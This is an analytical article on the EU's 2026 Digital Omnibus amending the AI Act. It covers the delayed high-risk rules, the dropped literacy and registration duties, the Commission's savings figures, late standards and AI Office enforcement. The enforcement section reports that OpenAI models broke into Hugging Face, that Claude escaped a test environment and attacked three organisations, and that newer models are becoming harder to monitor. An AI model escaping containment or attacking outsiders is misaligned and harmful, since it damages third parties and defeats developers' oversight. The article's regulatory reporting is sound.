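# The EU's AI omnibus: only a delay, or a change to the AI Act's substance?

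## The AI Act and the Commission's proposal to amend it

The Digital Omnibus on AI is a European Union law that amends the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. In the EU, an omnibus is a bill that amends several laws at once, usually with the stated aim of simplifying the rules. The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed this one on 19 November 2025. The European Parliament and the Council, in which the national governments sit, adopted it as Regulation (EU) 2026/1744. It took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the largest part of the AI Act was due to apply. Governments, companies, regulators and campaigners disagreed about whether it should only postpone the rules for high-risk AI systems or also change what the Act requires.

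### The Act and its original timetable

The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, entered into force on 1 August 2024. *What Does AI Success Look Like?* (2026), a comparison of international instruments for governing AI, describes the Act's tiers, in which duties increase with the harm that an AI system could do. Article 5 bans some practices, including social scoring. High-risk systems must meet requirements such as data governance, documentation, human oversight and robustness before they enter the market. Article 50 imposes transparency duties on certain other systems. For example, providers of generative AI must mark its output as artificial in a machine-readable format. Most remaining systems have few or no duties.

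An AI system can be high-risk because of its use or because of the product it belongs to. Annex III lists the uses, such as hiring, education and policing. Annex I lists EU product laws. An AI system, such as software in a medical device, can be high-risk if it is a product covered by one of those laws or a safety component of such a product. Most duties fall on the provider, which develops the system or puts it on the market, and fewer on the deployer, which uses it professionally. Article 6(3) lets a provider conclude that its Annex III system is not high-risk, for instance because it does only preparatory work. Under the 2024 text, the provider had to document that conclusion and register the system in an EU database.

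The AI Act has a separate chapter on general-purpose AI (GPAI) models, which can perform many tasks and serve as the basis of many systems. The AI Office, a department of the Commission, supervises these models.

Lawmakers staggered the Act's start dates. The bans and a duty on companies to ensure "AI literacy" among their staff applied from 2 February 2025, and the GPAI obligations from 2 August 2025. The transparency duties and the rules for Annex III systems were to follow on 2 August 2026, and those for Annex I systems on 2 August 2027. Companies expected to rely on harmonised standards. These are European technical standards, and companies that follow them are presumed to comply. By late 2025 the standards were behind schedule, and so was the naming of national authorities and the bodies that would certify some systems.

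### The turn to simplification

By then, the political mood had changed. In 2024 Mario Draghi, the former president of the European Central Bank, published a report on European competitiveness, which the Commission has cited ever since to argue that accumulated rules can hold companies back. Ursula von der Leyen, re-elected as Commission president that year, made competitiveness her priority. Her Commission set out to cut administrative burdens by 25% for all businesses and 35% for small and medium-sized enterprises (SMEs) by 2029. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) traces the digital package to this target. Many leaders in von der Leyen's own conservative party family thought she had regulated too much in her first term, according to *The EU's Digital Omnibus is heading in the wrong direction* (2026), a paper by the Jacques Delors Centre, a Berlin think tank.

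The Commission proposed the first omnibus, on corporate sustainability rules, on 26 February 2025. It proposed ten packages that year, on subjects from the environment to defence. In October the heads of government asked for more, including on digital law. Draghi had already called for a pause in applying parts of the AI Act, according to an essay on the constitutional law blog Verfassungsblog (2026).

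The Commission also held three consultations in spring 2025, on AI, cybersecurity and data, which drew 718 responses. A call for evidence in September and October drew 513, and a panel of SMEs drew 106. The European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2025), which accompanied the proposal, summarises the answers. In the consultation on AI, 77.5% of companies developing AI said their main difficulty was the timetable for the high-risk rules, given that the standards were late. Consumer groups and other NGOs, along with some standardisation bodies, said that slowing down would discourage companies from investing in compliance. Stakeholders also told the Commission repeatedly that in many cases they wanted clearer explanations of the rules more than different rules. These responses are good evidence for guidance and a delay, but weaker evidence for rewriting obligations.

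### What the Commission proposed

The European Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025) contained more than thirty amendments. Six changes mattered most in the later dispute:

- The high-risk rules would start only after the Commission had confirmed that standards or other compliance aids were available, and at the latest on 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for Annex I systems.
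- Providers that judged their Annex III systems not to be high-risk would no longer register them. They would still document the judgement and show it to authorities on request.
- Companies would lose their duty to ensure AI literacy. The Commission and member states would have to encourage it instead.
- Providers and deployers of any AI system or model could, under strict conditions, process sensitive personal data, such as data on health or ethnicity, to detect and correct bias. The Act gave this permission only to providers of high-risk systems.
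- Small mid-caps, companies that have just outgrown the SME category, would share some of the SMEs' privileges, including simpler documentation and lower maximum fines.
- The AI Office would become the sole supervisor of most AI systems whose provider also developed the GPAI model underneath, and of AI systems in very large online platforms and search engines.

Only the later high-risk dates are a stop-the-clock, a change that postpones obligations without altering their content. An amendment is substantive if, once every new date has passed, a company's obligations would differ from those under the 2024 text. The high-risk requirements would be the same, but the company would no longer have the literacy or registration duties. Goda Skiotytė, in *A Digital Omnibus*, a study for the Parliament's internal market committee, drew a similar line between administrative simplification and a "more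 substantive recalibration of safeguards". A substantive change does not necessarily weaken the law, however. Moving supervision to the AI Office changes who enforces it, and a well-staffed office might enforce it more strictly than some national authorities would.

The distinction between delay and substance is a little less clear than the test suggests, because a delay can also change which systems must comply. Under Article 111(2) of the Act, a high-risk system already on the market when the rules begin to apply stays outside them until its design changes significantly. The Commission's text tied that cut-off to the new dates, and its recitals extended the exemption to later units of the same type and model. A longer delay therefore allows more products onto the market that may never have to comply. Systems meant for public authorities are an exception and have until August 2030 to comply.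 A delay can also fail to achieve its purpose, since a provider waiting for a missing standard may still be waiting when the new date arrives, as a September 2026 essay on Verfassungsblog objected.

### The Commission's case and its savings estimate

The Commission argued that without standards, guidance and functioning authorities, compliance would cost more than lawmakers had expected and the high-risk rules might not work in practice. It gave separate reasons for each of the other changes. It said that a uniform literacy duty was ill-suited to companies of very different kinds and burdened small ones, that registering systems that posed no significant risk was disproportionate, and that bias can also lead to discrimination in systems outside the high-risk category. It also argued that, because experts on large models are scarce, one office could handle supervision more efficiently than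 27 national administrations. In the Commission's view, none of these changes lowered the protection of health, safety or fundamental rights.

It put the savings at €297.2 million to €433.2 million a year. The up to €5 billion by 2029 in the European Commission's *Simpler digital rules to help EU businesses grow* (2025) refers to the whole digital package, which also covered data protection and cybersecurity. The AI figure is the sum of five estimates:

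| Change | Calculation | Saving per year |
|---|---|---|
| No literacy duty on companies | 222,750 companies using AI × €1,000 | €222.75 million |
| Later high-risk dates | 34% of €200–600 million in compliance and verification costs | €68–204 million |
| Supervision by the AI Office | 62 fewer full-time staff × €60,000 | about €3.7 million |
| Relief for small mid-caps | 1,250 companies × €2,000 | €2.5 million |
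| No registration of exempted systems | 1,485 companies × €100 | €148,500 |

The literacy change accounts for between half and three quarters of the total, so most of the promised saving comes from a substantive amendment and not from the delay. It is also the least certain figure in the table. The Commission had no impact assessment to draw on, because Parliament and Council had added the literacy duty during the negotiations on the original Act. It relied instead on 44 responses to a survey of companies in the AI Pact, its voluntary programme for early compliance. About 36% of respondents put their extra annual cost between zero and €10,000. Large companies were over-represented, and many companies would train their staff anyway, so the Commission settled on an average of up to €1,000.

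The estimate for the delay is based on the same survey. Asked how much costs would rise without standards, 20% of respondents expected an increase of more than 80%, 13.33% expected 50–80%, and 26.67% expected 20–50%. The others gave no figure. Counting them as expecting no increase, which is a cautious assumption, gives an average of 34%. But those percentages fit a group of only 15 or 30 respondents, which is a weak basis for a sum of up to €204 million. The Commission also counted the saving as recurring, although it can last only until the standards arrive or the final dates pass.

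The Jacques Delors Centre raised a more basic objection, that the Commission had counted savings and ignored costs. Dropping registration would save each company €100, but authorities may have to spend more to find systems that providers have wrongly exempted, and the public will know less about those systems. Governments would also have to pay for the training and information that were to replace the literacy duty, and companies that had prepared for August 2026 had already spent money. The criticism is correct for four of the five items, including the two that make up nearly all of the total. The exception is the calculation for the AI Office, which subtracts 55 new EU posts from the 117 that member states would otherwise need.

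### The missing impact assessment

An impact assessment compares several ways of reaching a policy goal and estimates the economic, social and environmental effects of each. Under a 2016 agreement with Parliament and the Council, the Commission carries one out for initiatives likely to have significant effects. It did not do so for the omnibus, explaining that the amendments were "technical in nature" and that there were no options it could usefully compare.

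The Commission offered its staff working document in place of an assessment. The document describes the problems and the stakeholders' views, and includes the savings table and about two pages on other effects. In it, the Commission conceded that a delay could postpone the Act's benefits for fundamental rights, but judged this proportionate because applying unworkable or extremely costly rules would restrict the freedom to conduct a business. Critics who describe the document as a list of savings overlook this substantive argument, but it fills only one paragraph and concerns only the delay. The Commission did not estimate how many people high-risk systems would affect in the meantime, or examine how the loss of registration or of the literacy duty might affect rights.

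The claim that there was nothing to compare is hard to accept, because a proposed change can always be compared with the law as it stands, as the legal scholar Herwig Hofmann pointed out in Verfassungsblog's *This Is Not Simplification* (2026). EU law permits limits on fundamental rights only where they are proportionate, he argued, and nobody can judge that without looking at alternatives. Hofmann took his examples from the separate data omnibus, where the Commission wanted to narrow the definition of personal data and the threat to rights was more direct, but his point about alternatives also applies to the AI bill. The Commission could have compared a fixed new date with one that depended on standards, or a literacy duty for every company with one for larger companies only. Omitting the comparison may still have been lawful. As the Delors Centre acknowledged, the EU's Court of Justice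 does not always demand a formal assessment, only enough information to judge proportionality.

Six days after the Commission published the AI omnibus, the European Ombudsman, the EU's watchdog for maladministration, issued her *Recommendation on the European Commission's compliance with 'Better Regulation' rules* (2025). She found maladministration in how the Commission had prepared earlier bills, including the sustainability omnibus and bills on farming and migrant smuggling, all without impact assessments. The Commission answered that its Better Regulation rules, the internal guidelines on preparing laws, are not binding and allow exemptions in urgent cases. It added that it had to propose delay and simplification together in the sustainability bill, since the process would otherwise have taken longer and left companies less certain.

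In February 2026 the Commission promised to record and publish its reasons for future exemptions. In April it listed criteria for urgency, including a "political context creating a need for urgent action", which could cover almost anything the Commission wants to do quickly. The European Ombudsman closed the cases in June with her *Decision on the European Commission's compliance with its 'Better Regulation' rules* (2026), remarking that the Commission's concrete steps remained unclear. Her findings do not apply directly to the AI omnibus, because she did not examine it and the Commission had cited the technical nature of the changes, not urgency.

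### "Simplification" or "deregulation"

In a briefing, I-Com (2026), an Italian research institute, reported that many feared the digital package would affect fundamental rights too much, while others found its simplification too modest. Much of the dispute concerned the Commission's assurance that its amendments would not change which AI systems are regulated or the substantive requirements for them. This is correct in a narrow sense, because a high-risk system would eventually have to meet the same requirements for data, documentation and oversight. But the Commission also proposed to delete companies' literacy and registration duties, so "technical" is a poor description of the amendments.

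Most legal scholars took positions between the two slogans. In *Structural Challenges of EU Digital Legislation* (2026), Braun, Grützmacher and colleagues welcomed the aim of simplification and the wider permission to use sensitive data to counter bias. They also found that some amendments presented as clarifications alter the level of protection, which they accepted where the change was appropriate. They did not think the change to the AI literacy duty was appropriate. The Commission had criticised the duty as one-size-fits-all, but the existing article already let companies adapt their measures to their circumstances. In *From a Right-Based Approach to Competitiveness?* (2026), De Gregorio and Ruschemeier called the package a deregulatory turn but warned against reading it simply as deregulation, because the EU was also planning further digital laws.

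Braun and colleagues instead saw the overlap between EU digital laws as the main problem. A single cyberattack can trigger separate reporting duties under data protection law, two cybersecurity laws and the AI Act, which takes extra time without protecting anyone better. They proposed that compliance with one law should count towards equivalent duties in another. The AI omnibus did a little of this, for example by giving certification bodies a single application procedure under the AI Act and product law. The Commission promised guidance on most other overlaps.

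## Delaying the high-risk rules

### Who wanted a pause

The campaign to "stop the clock" on the AI Act began several months before the Commission published its proposal. In July 2025 the heads of more than forty European companies, including Airbus, Mercedes-Benz and the French AI developer Mistral, signed an open letter asking for a two-year pause in the high-risk rules and in the GPAI obligations due to start that August. In a speech that September, Draghi asked for a pause in the high-risk rules only, until the EU better understood their drawbacks.

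Bitkom, Germany's association of digital companies, wanted a delay of at least 24 months. Its *Position Paper on the Call for Evidence on the Digital Omnibus* explained that the main standards were unlikely to be ready before December 2026. That is a good reason for some delay, but it does not by itself justify 24 months. Standards finished in December 2026 would have come four months too late for the Annex III rules, so most of the extra time would have gone to putting the standards into practice.

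The German government asked for less. In October 2025 it sent Brussels a list of demands that included a one-year delay for both Annex I and Annex III systems, according to heise online's *Federal government wants to massively revise EU AI rules*. It also asked for changes to the Act's substance. On 18 November, the day before the proposal, the French and German digital ministers both backed a postponement at a summit in Berlin, according to Euronews' *France, Germany support simplification push for digital rules* (2025). The French minister, Anne Le Hénanff, said that uncertainty about the Act was slowing innovation while the United States and China were ahead. Her German colleague, Karsten Wildberger, said he would rather let companies build products first and then look closely at their safety than rule out every risk in advance. He objects to the design of the Act, which requires checks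 before a high-risk system enters the market, and a delay would not change that.

The Commission seems to have decided late to delay the high-risk rules. On 10 November, Table.Media's *Digital Omnibus* (2025) reported that the draft left the AI Act's dates unchanged. Eight days later, Euronews described a draft that postponed the high-risk rules until December 2027. By then, MEPs from several groups, from The Left to the liberal Renew, had signalled that they would vote against the package. Some of them suspected large technology companies of stalling to avoid complying.

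### How late the standards were

The main argument for delay was that companies could not sensibly prepare without harmonised standards. The Act states its requirements in general terms. For instance, a high-risk system must reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy, and a standard turns that phrase into procedures that an engineer can follow and an auditor can check. CEN and CENELEC, two European standards bodies, write the standards. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission then checks whether a published standard reflects the law, and companies gain a presumption of compliance only once the Official Journal carries a reference to the standard.

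The Commission requested the standards in May 2023 and wanted them by April 2025. It later extended the deadline to August 2025, and CEN and CENELEC missed both dates, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that Parliament's research service updated in October 2026. *AI Agents Under EU Law* lists seven main drafts as of January 2026, covering quality management, risk management, logging and human oversight, accuracy and robustness, cybersecurity, dataset quality, and bias. Only the quality management draft had been through public enquiry, the stage at which national standards bodies and others comment on a text.

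iTeh Standards' catalogue entries for *AI Risk Management*, *prEN 18229-1* and *prEN 18282* give dates for three of the other draft standards. The drafts on risk management and logging were due to reach public enquiry in February 2025 but reached it in May 2026, about fifteen months late. The cybersecurity draft was about eight months late.

Part of the reason is the way CEN and CENELEC work. Their committee on AI seeks consensus among companies, researchers, NGOs and other groups, and its standards have to suit uses as different as medicine and policing. In October 2025 the two bodies tried to speed up the work. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) explains that a small group of experts would finish six of the most delayed drafts, and that a draft that did well at public enquiry could skip the final vote. Work on the next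 version would start at once and incorporate comments from the enquiry. This saves time, but companies that adopt the first version may soon have to adapt to a second.

The Commission also added a step by assessing drafts before public enquiry, not only at the end. The risk management draft was finished in December 2025 and then went to the Commission, according to the European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026). It reached public enquiry five months later. The hurry did not end complaints about how open the process was. In *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026), published in late November, the European Ombudsman called on the Commission to make the work more transparent.

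CEN and CENELEC had aimed to have the standards available by the end of 2026. They published the first, on quality management, in July and described it in CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026). Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* records that the Commission's decision giving it legal effect appeared on 14 October. The other standards were still in development that month. Germany's standards body was taking comments on the risk management standard until 11 November, according to DIN's *AI Risk Management* (2026), and that standard is due to be published on 30 March 2027. The Commission's factual claim was therefore correct, because no company could have relied on a harmonised standard for any of the high-risk requirements on 2 August 2026, the original start date for Annex III systems.

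### Missing authorities and missing guidance

In the recitals of the final law, Official Journal of the European Union's *Regulation 2026/1744* (2026), lawmakers cited both standards and the slow creation of national supervision and certification as reasons for the delay. Member states had until August 2025 to name the authorities that would police the market and those that would approve certification bodies. In early 2026 several still had no enforcement body, according to Digital Watch's *Commission delays high risk AI guidance*. Germany suggested a later deadline, or a grace period before the Commission took legal action against states that missed the deadline, and Ireland wanted the other governments to consider the idea.

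The Commission also missed its 2 February 2026 deadline for publishing guidelines on which systems count as high-risk. Civil society groups argued in a joint analysis, presented in AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Omnibus*, that the Commission should have worked on guidance, resources, enforcement and timely standards instead of reopening the law. They have a point, since the institutions that proposed and supported the delay had helped make it necessary. But companies cannot appoint national authorities or write the Commission's guidelines, and enforcing the original date would have made them bear the consequences of those failures.

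### The case against waiting

Critics also doubted that the missing standards mattered so much. Caroli (2025) pointed out in *First thoughts on the Digital Omnibus* that standards are voluntary and companies can show compliance in other ways. Caroli, who worked on the Act for Parliament, considered the member states' delays the bigger problem, because the law cannot operate without authorities to enforce it.

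She is right about most Annex III systems, whose providers assess their own compliance whether or not a standard exists. Biometric systems, such as those for remote face recognition, are an exception. Under Article 43 of the Act, their providers may assess themselves only if they have applied harmonised standards or "common specifications", which the Commission can write when standards are not ready. Otherwise they need an outside certification body, and member states had been slow to designate those. For other providers the difficulty was practical, because without a standard they had to interpret the requirements alone and risk a fine if an authority disagreed. A company with a large legal department can bear that risk more easily. The Commission could have written common specifications instead of postponing the rules, although drafting them would also have taken time.

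A delay disadvantages the people whose job applications, exams or loan requests these systems assess. Data protection and equality law already give them some protection, but those laws do not require a provider to test a hiring system for accuracy, or to design it so that a person can oversee it, before selling it.

Some products may never have to meet the high-risk requirements because, as the law firm Cooley notes, lawmakers kept the exemption for systems already on the market and for later units of the same model. A company that sells its first copy of a recruitment program to a private employer in November 2027 can keep selling it unchanged in 2028 without meeting the requirements. This gives providers a reason to launch products shortly before the deadline and then avoid redesigning them.

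The delay also disadvantaged companies that had prepared for August 2026, because they had paid for documentation and testing and would compete for sixteen more months with rivals that had not. Most of that work keeps its value because the requirements for high-risk systems remain largely the same, though some of it may need redoing if the final standards differ from what a company assumed. The disadvantage is mostly temporary, and it is a weaker objection to the delay than the one about people affected by the systems.

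### The Commission's trigger

The Commission's text, reproduced in William Fry's *EU Digital Omnibus Proposal* (2025), tied the start of the high-risk rules to a Commission decision confirming that "adequate measures in support of compliance" were available. The rules would apply to Annex III systems six months after that decision and to Annex I systems twelve months after it, or on the final dates if those came first.

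If the Commission had given its confirmation on 1 March 2027, the Annex III rules would have started on 1 September 2027, three months before their final date, and the Annex I rules on 1 March 2028, five months before theirs. If it had given its confirmation on 1 September 2027, the six months' notice would have run until March 2028, so the Annex III rules would have started on their final date, 2 December 2027. A confirmation could have brought the Annex III rules forward only if the Commission had given it before 2 June 2027.

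The idea was attractive because, if the only reason for the delay was that companies lacked tools, it should end once they had them. But companies would not have known their deadline until six months before it, and the Commission would have gained power over when a law passed by Parliament and Council took effect. Caroli was surprised that this was legally possible. She also thought it gave companies hoping for the latest date a reason to slow down the standards. Industry representatives could act on this because they sit on the committee that writes the standards, although companies that want clear rules have the opposite interest.

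National governments preferred the certainty of fixed dates. The Council of the EU's *MS comments on the second Presidency compromise text* (2026) contains their written comments from February 2026 on a draft that already included such dates. Ireland called fixed and predictable extensions "essential to provide legal certainty for all stakeholders". Denmark agreed with the fixed dates and said that a targeted extension should remain the main aim of the omnibus. It also pointed out that the draft postponed the guidance on the high-risk requirements together with the requirements themselves. Denmark wanted the guidance at least six months before the rules applied, since companies gain little from a later deadline if the guidance comes equally late.

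Parliament and the Council then adopted fixed dates. The rules therefore cannot start early if the standards are ready, and they will start without the standards if the work is delayed again, unless lawmakers amend the Act once more. Losing the option of an early start probably matters little. The Commission took about three months to give legal effect to the quality management standard. At the same pace, a risk management standard published at the end of March 2027 would have legal effect around the start of July, too late to bring forward the Annex III rules under the Commission's own formula. Only a decision based on guidance, without the full set of standards, could have brought them forward by much.

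### The new dates

The final law changed three start dates for companies:

| Rules | 2024 text | Commission's proposal | Final law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annex III systems | 2 August 2026 | Six months after confirmation, at latest 2 December 2027 | 2 December 2027 |
| Annex I systems | 2 August 2027 | Twelve months after confirmation, at latest 2 August 2028 | 2 August 2028 |
| Marking of AI-generated content, for systems on the market before 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2026 | 2 February 2027 | 2 December 2026 |

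The omnibus delayed the rules for Annex III systems by sixteen months, which was more than the German government had requested but less than Bitkom or the signatories of the July letter wanted. It delayed the rules for Annex I systems by one year, as the German government had requested.

The omnibus also delayed the duty to mark AI-generated content, to give providers time to add machine-readable marks to products they had already released. This delay was unrelated to the missing high-risk standards, and systems launched from 2 August 2026 had to comply at once. Caroli thought the grace period one of the least controversial parts of the proposal, but it also prolonged the risk from deceptive content, such as the fake AI video that showed the candidate Catherine Connolly withdrawing from the Irish presidential election of 2025. Lawmakers cut the grace period from the six months the Commission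 had proposed to four, so it ended on 2 December 2026.

Companies learned of the new high-risk dates very late. Caroli had warned of this in November 2025, arguing that the Commission could have proposed a separate amendment changing only the dates, which Parliament and Council might have passed within a couple of months. Because the delay was combined with disputed substantive changes, she thought the bill might not pass by August 2026 and the old rules would then apply for a few months. Finland made a similar complaint in February, when other governments wanted to add new bans to the bill, and said companies and public bodies needed to know the requirements well before August.

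Parliament approved the omnibus on 16 June and the Council on 29 June, according to the final text from the Council of the EU (2026). The Official Journal published the law nine days before the original deadline. William Fry had advised clients in December 2025 to keep preparing because the omnibus might not pass.

### What more time can fix

Some critics objected that the omnibus delayed too much and changed too little. The legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo argues in Verfassungsblog's *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026) that the Act's main problems lie in its design. She says a standard written for every sector may work in one and mean almost nothing in another. Some products need an assessment under the AI Act and another under product law. The omnibus lets a single certification body carry out both, but that helps only if enough bodies are qualified to do so. She also doubts that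 companies will volunteer for regulatory sandboxes, in which they test systems under an authority's supervision. A company that follows the agreed plan in good faith avoids fines but remains liable for any harm. The omnibus gave member states more time, until August 2027, to open at least one sandbox each, but it also created a new one at EU level.

Raposo underestimates how much the delay can help with the standards. One standard now has legal effect, and at least three more have reached public enquiry. If the risk management standard appears on schedule, providers of Annex III systems will have about eight months to apply it before December 2027. That is a short time, but the original timetable would have left them none. Her points about overlapping assessments and scarce certification bodies are stronger, because a delay does not make two procedures compatible. Yet when the Commission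 proposed the omnibus, no company had operated under the high-risk rules, so a thorough redesign would have rested on predictions about how they would work. Caroli found it odd even to simplify a law that applied only in part.

AI agents are a harder case. These are systems that plan and carry out a series of actions with outside tools, such as email or payment software, with little human involvement. *AI Agents Under EU Law* concludes that a high-risk agent cannot currently meet the Act's requirements if its behaviour drifts in ways nobody can trace. Its provider could not tell whether the agent was still adapting as foreseen or had changed enough to need a new assessment. In early 2026 the AI Office had published no guidance specifically on agents, and recent research on attacks against them had come too late for the draft cybersecurity standard.

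A later date gives the standards bodies time to take that research into account and the AI Office time to write guidance, but it cannot make an untraceable system traceable. The high-risk rules are arguably meant to keep such a system out of hiring or policing until its provider can explain how it has changed. If so, the system's failure to meet them is a flaw in the product rather than in the Act.

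## Rules already in force: general-purpose models, banned uses and AI literacy

Lawmakers could postpone the high-risk rules because they did not yet apply. The GPAI obligations, the bans in Article 5 and the literacy duty already applied when the Commission proposed the omnibus, so changing any of them meant reopening the Act. Lawmakers left the GPAI obligations almost unchanged, added to the bans and softened the literacy duty.

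### The obligations for general-purpose models

Since 2 August 2025, providers of new general-purpose AI models have had to document them, give information about them to companies that build on them, adopt a policy on EU copyright law and publish a summary of the training data. Providers of models released earlier have until August 2027 to comply. Providers of models with "systemic risk" must also test the models, assess and reduce risks that could spread across the EU, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations falls into this category.

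Independent experts drafted a code of practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, explaining in more detail how to meet these duties. Signing it is voluntary, but companies that don't sign must show compliance another way. The AI Office could not enforce the duties for the first year. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand information, evaluate models itself, order a provider to reduce a risk or withdraw a model, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

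### Who wanted them changed

The pause that company heads requested in July 2025 would also have covered the GPAI obligations. Agence Europe's *Despite appeal from industry, European Commission not opening door* reported that the Commission was unwilling to consider a general grace period at that stage. Missing standards were a weaker argument for delaying the GPAI obligations, because the code of practice served the purpose that standards were meant to serve for high-risk systems. But the code appeared only about three weeks before the obligations began.

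Meta refused to sign the code that month. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, said the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, while Elon Musk's xAI accepted only the chapter on safety and security. Meta still has to meet its legal obligations despite refusing to sign.

The US government also objected. In February 2025 Vice President JD Vance warned at a summit in Paris that excessive regulation could kill the AI industry. In April the US mission to the EU wrote to the Commission to oppose the draft code, according to Bloomberg.

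These requests are well documented, but their influence is harder to establish. Agence Europe's *European Commission pressured to agree to postponement* described the Commission as acting under pressure from the United States, among others, when it proposed the omnibus. 5Rights Foundation's *Open Joint Letter against the Delaying and Reopening of the AI Act* (2025), from civil society groups, cited a report by the lobbying watchdog Corporate Europe Observatory, which argued that large technology companies had weakened the code. Both claims are plausible. However, Washington had objected to the GPAI obligations in particular and lawmakers kept them, which is hard to reconcile with strong American influence over the omnibus. Pressure may have mattered earlier, while the experts were drafting the code, or in creating the general wish to simplify.

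Brando Benifei and Carme Artigas, who had led the negotiations on the Act for Parliament and the Council respectively, pushed in the other direction. In *Letter to Virkkunen about AI code* (2025), they urged Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, to reject any code that did not protect society against systemic risks, including risks to fundamental rights and democracy.

The omnibus made one small change to the chapter on general-purpose AI models. The Commission can no longer approve a code of practice by a formal legal act, which would have given the code general validity across the EU. It now only publishes an assessment of whether a code is adequate, and providers can still rely on a code it finds adequate.

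### The safety organisations' case

Organisations concerned with the dangers of advanced AI defended the GPAI rules mainly because voluntary cooperation can stop at any time. Jimmy Farrell of the think tank Pour Demain made this argument after Anthropic presented Claude Mythos Preview, a model that had found thousands of vulnerabilities in critical internet infrastructure. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #101* reports that the UK's AI Security Institute published tests of the model's hacking abilities within six days. Farrell objected that the British approach depends on providers' goodwill, whereas the AI Act obliges them to address such risks throughout a model's life. He is right about the legal difference, but the British institute acted quickly, and the AI Office could not yet enforce the Act's obligations.

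CeSIA, a French centre for AI safety, argued in *À qui profite la simplification des règles ?* that postponing the high-risk rules weakened the protection of citizens and would encourage further requests to relax EU law. The omnibus kept the obligations for general-purpose models, which is slight evidence against that prediction, though CeSIA was warning about later rounds of changes.

The Future of Life Institute, a US non-profit that had argued since 2021 that the Act should cover general-purpose AI, now publishes a newsletter on the Act's implementation. In November 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) described an open letter to the EU's heads of government from CeSIA, Pour Demain and The Future Society, another AI governance organisation. Two MEPs and several researchers, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell, also signed. The signatories wanted the Commission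 to use all its powers where necessary, from evaluating models to removing them from the market. They also objected that the strictest obligations depend on what providers declare about their own models, and wanted the EU to be able to check those claims, such as how much computing power a company used or how a model performed in tests. This second request goes further than defending the existing rules. It is also the more useful part of the letter, because the power to demand information from providers does little for an authority that cannot verify it.

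### More systems for the AI Office

The omnibus changed who supervises many systems built on general-purpose models, but not the obligations for the models themselves. The final law largely follows the Commission's proposal to make the AI Office the sole supervisor of systems built on their provider's own model and of AI in very large online platforms and search engines. It adds systems built on a model from another company in the provider's group. The 2024 text already gave the AI Office powers over systems whose provider also made the model, but it did not exclude national authorities.

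OpenAI's ChatGPT, for example, comes under the AI Office. A recruitment program that a German start-up builds on an OpenAI model stays with the German authority, and so does a German employer that uses ChatGPT. National authorities also keep several kinds of system even where one company made both the system and the model:

- systems related to products covered by the laws in Annex I
- systems for critical infrastructure, such as electricity or water supply
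- certain systems provided by police forces, border authorities and financial institutions
- systems used in the administration of justice

The European Data Protection Supervisor remains responsible for systems used by the EU's own institutions.

For the systems it supervises, the AI Office can enter business premises, copy records, question staff and make a company's promises legally binding. It can impose daily penalties on companies that refuse to cooperate. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) adds that the Office can recover its costs from companies that break the rules. A national authority that suspects a breach can ask the AI Office to act. The Office must reply within four months but may decline the request.

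Whether this strengthens enforcement depends partly on money. Lawmakers promised the AI Office adequate resources "without prejudice to the budgetary procedure", so the amount is still open to negotiation. The Act requires national authorities to be independent, but the AI Office is part of the Commission, which negotiates with Washington on trade. Concentrating supervision in the office makes good use of scarce experts, but gives foreign governments and large companies a single place to apply pressure.

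### The first enforcement

The Commission first used its new powers over providers of general-purpose AI models in late August 2026, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. It asked some developers of the most advanced models how they prevented theft of their models, what access they gave outside evaluators and how they monitored use after release. Separately, it asked more than 30 companies about copyright. Some had not published the required summary of their training data, and others had not answered informal questions. If a company ignores a request, the Commission can send a second one and fine the company for not answering it.

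By then, two incidents had made the security questions more urgent. OpenAI disclosed in July that its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Anthropic reported that its model Claude had reached the internet during tests and attacked three organisations. On 11 September, Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier told such providers to "get their house in order" and said that the Commission could even recall models in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

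In October Virkkunen announced that the AI Office had sent requests for information, and the press reported that they had gone to OpenAI and Anthropic. According to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays a Euronews report, the office had judged that the documents the two companies volunteered were insufficient. This supports Farrell's point about goodwill. By November, Uuk writes, the Commission wanted to know how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and how the companies had changed their safety practices. It also asked about reports that new models were becoming harder to monitor.

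Bloomberg then reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations, which could begin in December or January. According to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026), the Commission said it was still assessing the companies' replies. So four months after its powers began, the Commission had asked many questions but had not opened a formal case against either company.

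It is unclear whether the Act covers models that escape from a test environment. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raised the question, and Constantin (2026), in *'AI must remain under human direction'*, reported that lawyers disputed the Act's reach. Article 2 exempts research and testing before a model enters the market, but Article 55 requires providers of models with systemic risk to assess and reduce risks from a model's development as well as its sale and use. The Commission could argue that a developer which let a model attack outsiders had failed in that duty. This would be easier to argue for a model already on sale than for an unreleased one. The omnibus amended other parts of Article 2 but did not clarify the exemption for research and testing.

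### A new ban on sexual deepfakes

The Commission had not proposed any change to Article 5. The demand for one followed a scandal around the turn of the year, when users of the social network X used Grok, xAI's chatbot, to undress women and children in photographs. Spain proposed that the omnibus ban AI systems that produce such images.

Other governments responded in the February comments published by the Council of the EU. Ireland supported the ban but wanted careful drafting to avoid unintended effects. Belgium wanted protection before harm occurs, provided it did not delay the omnibus. Slovenia agreed with the aim but warned against duplicating existing law. Finland opposed new bans because they could delay the omnibus.

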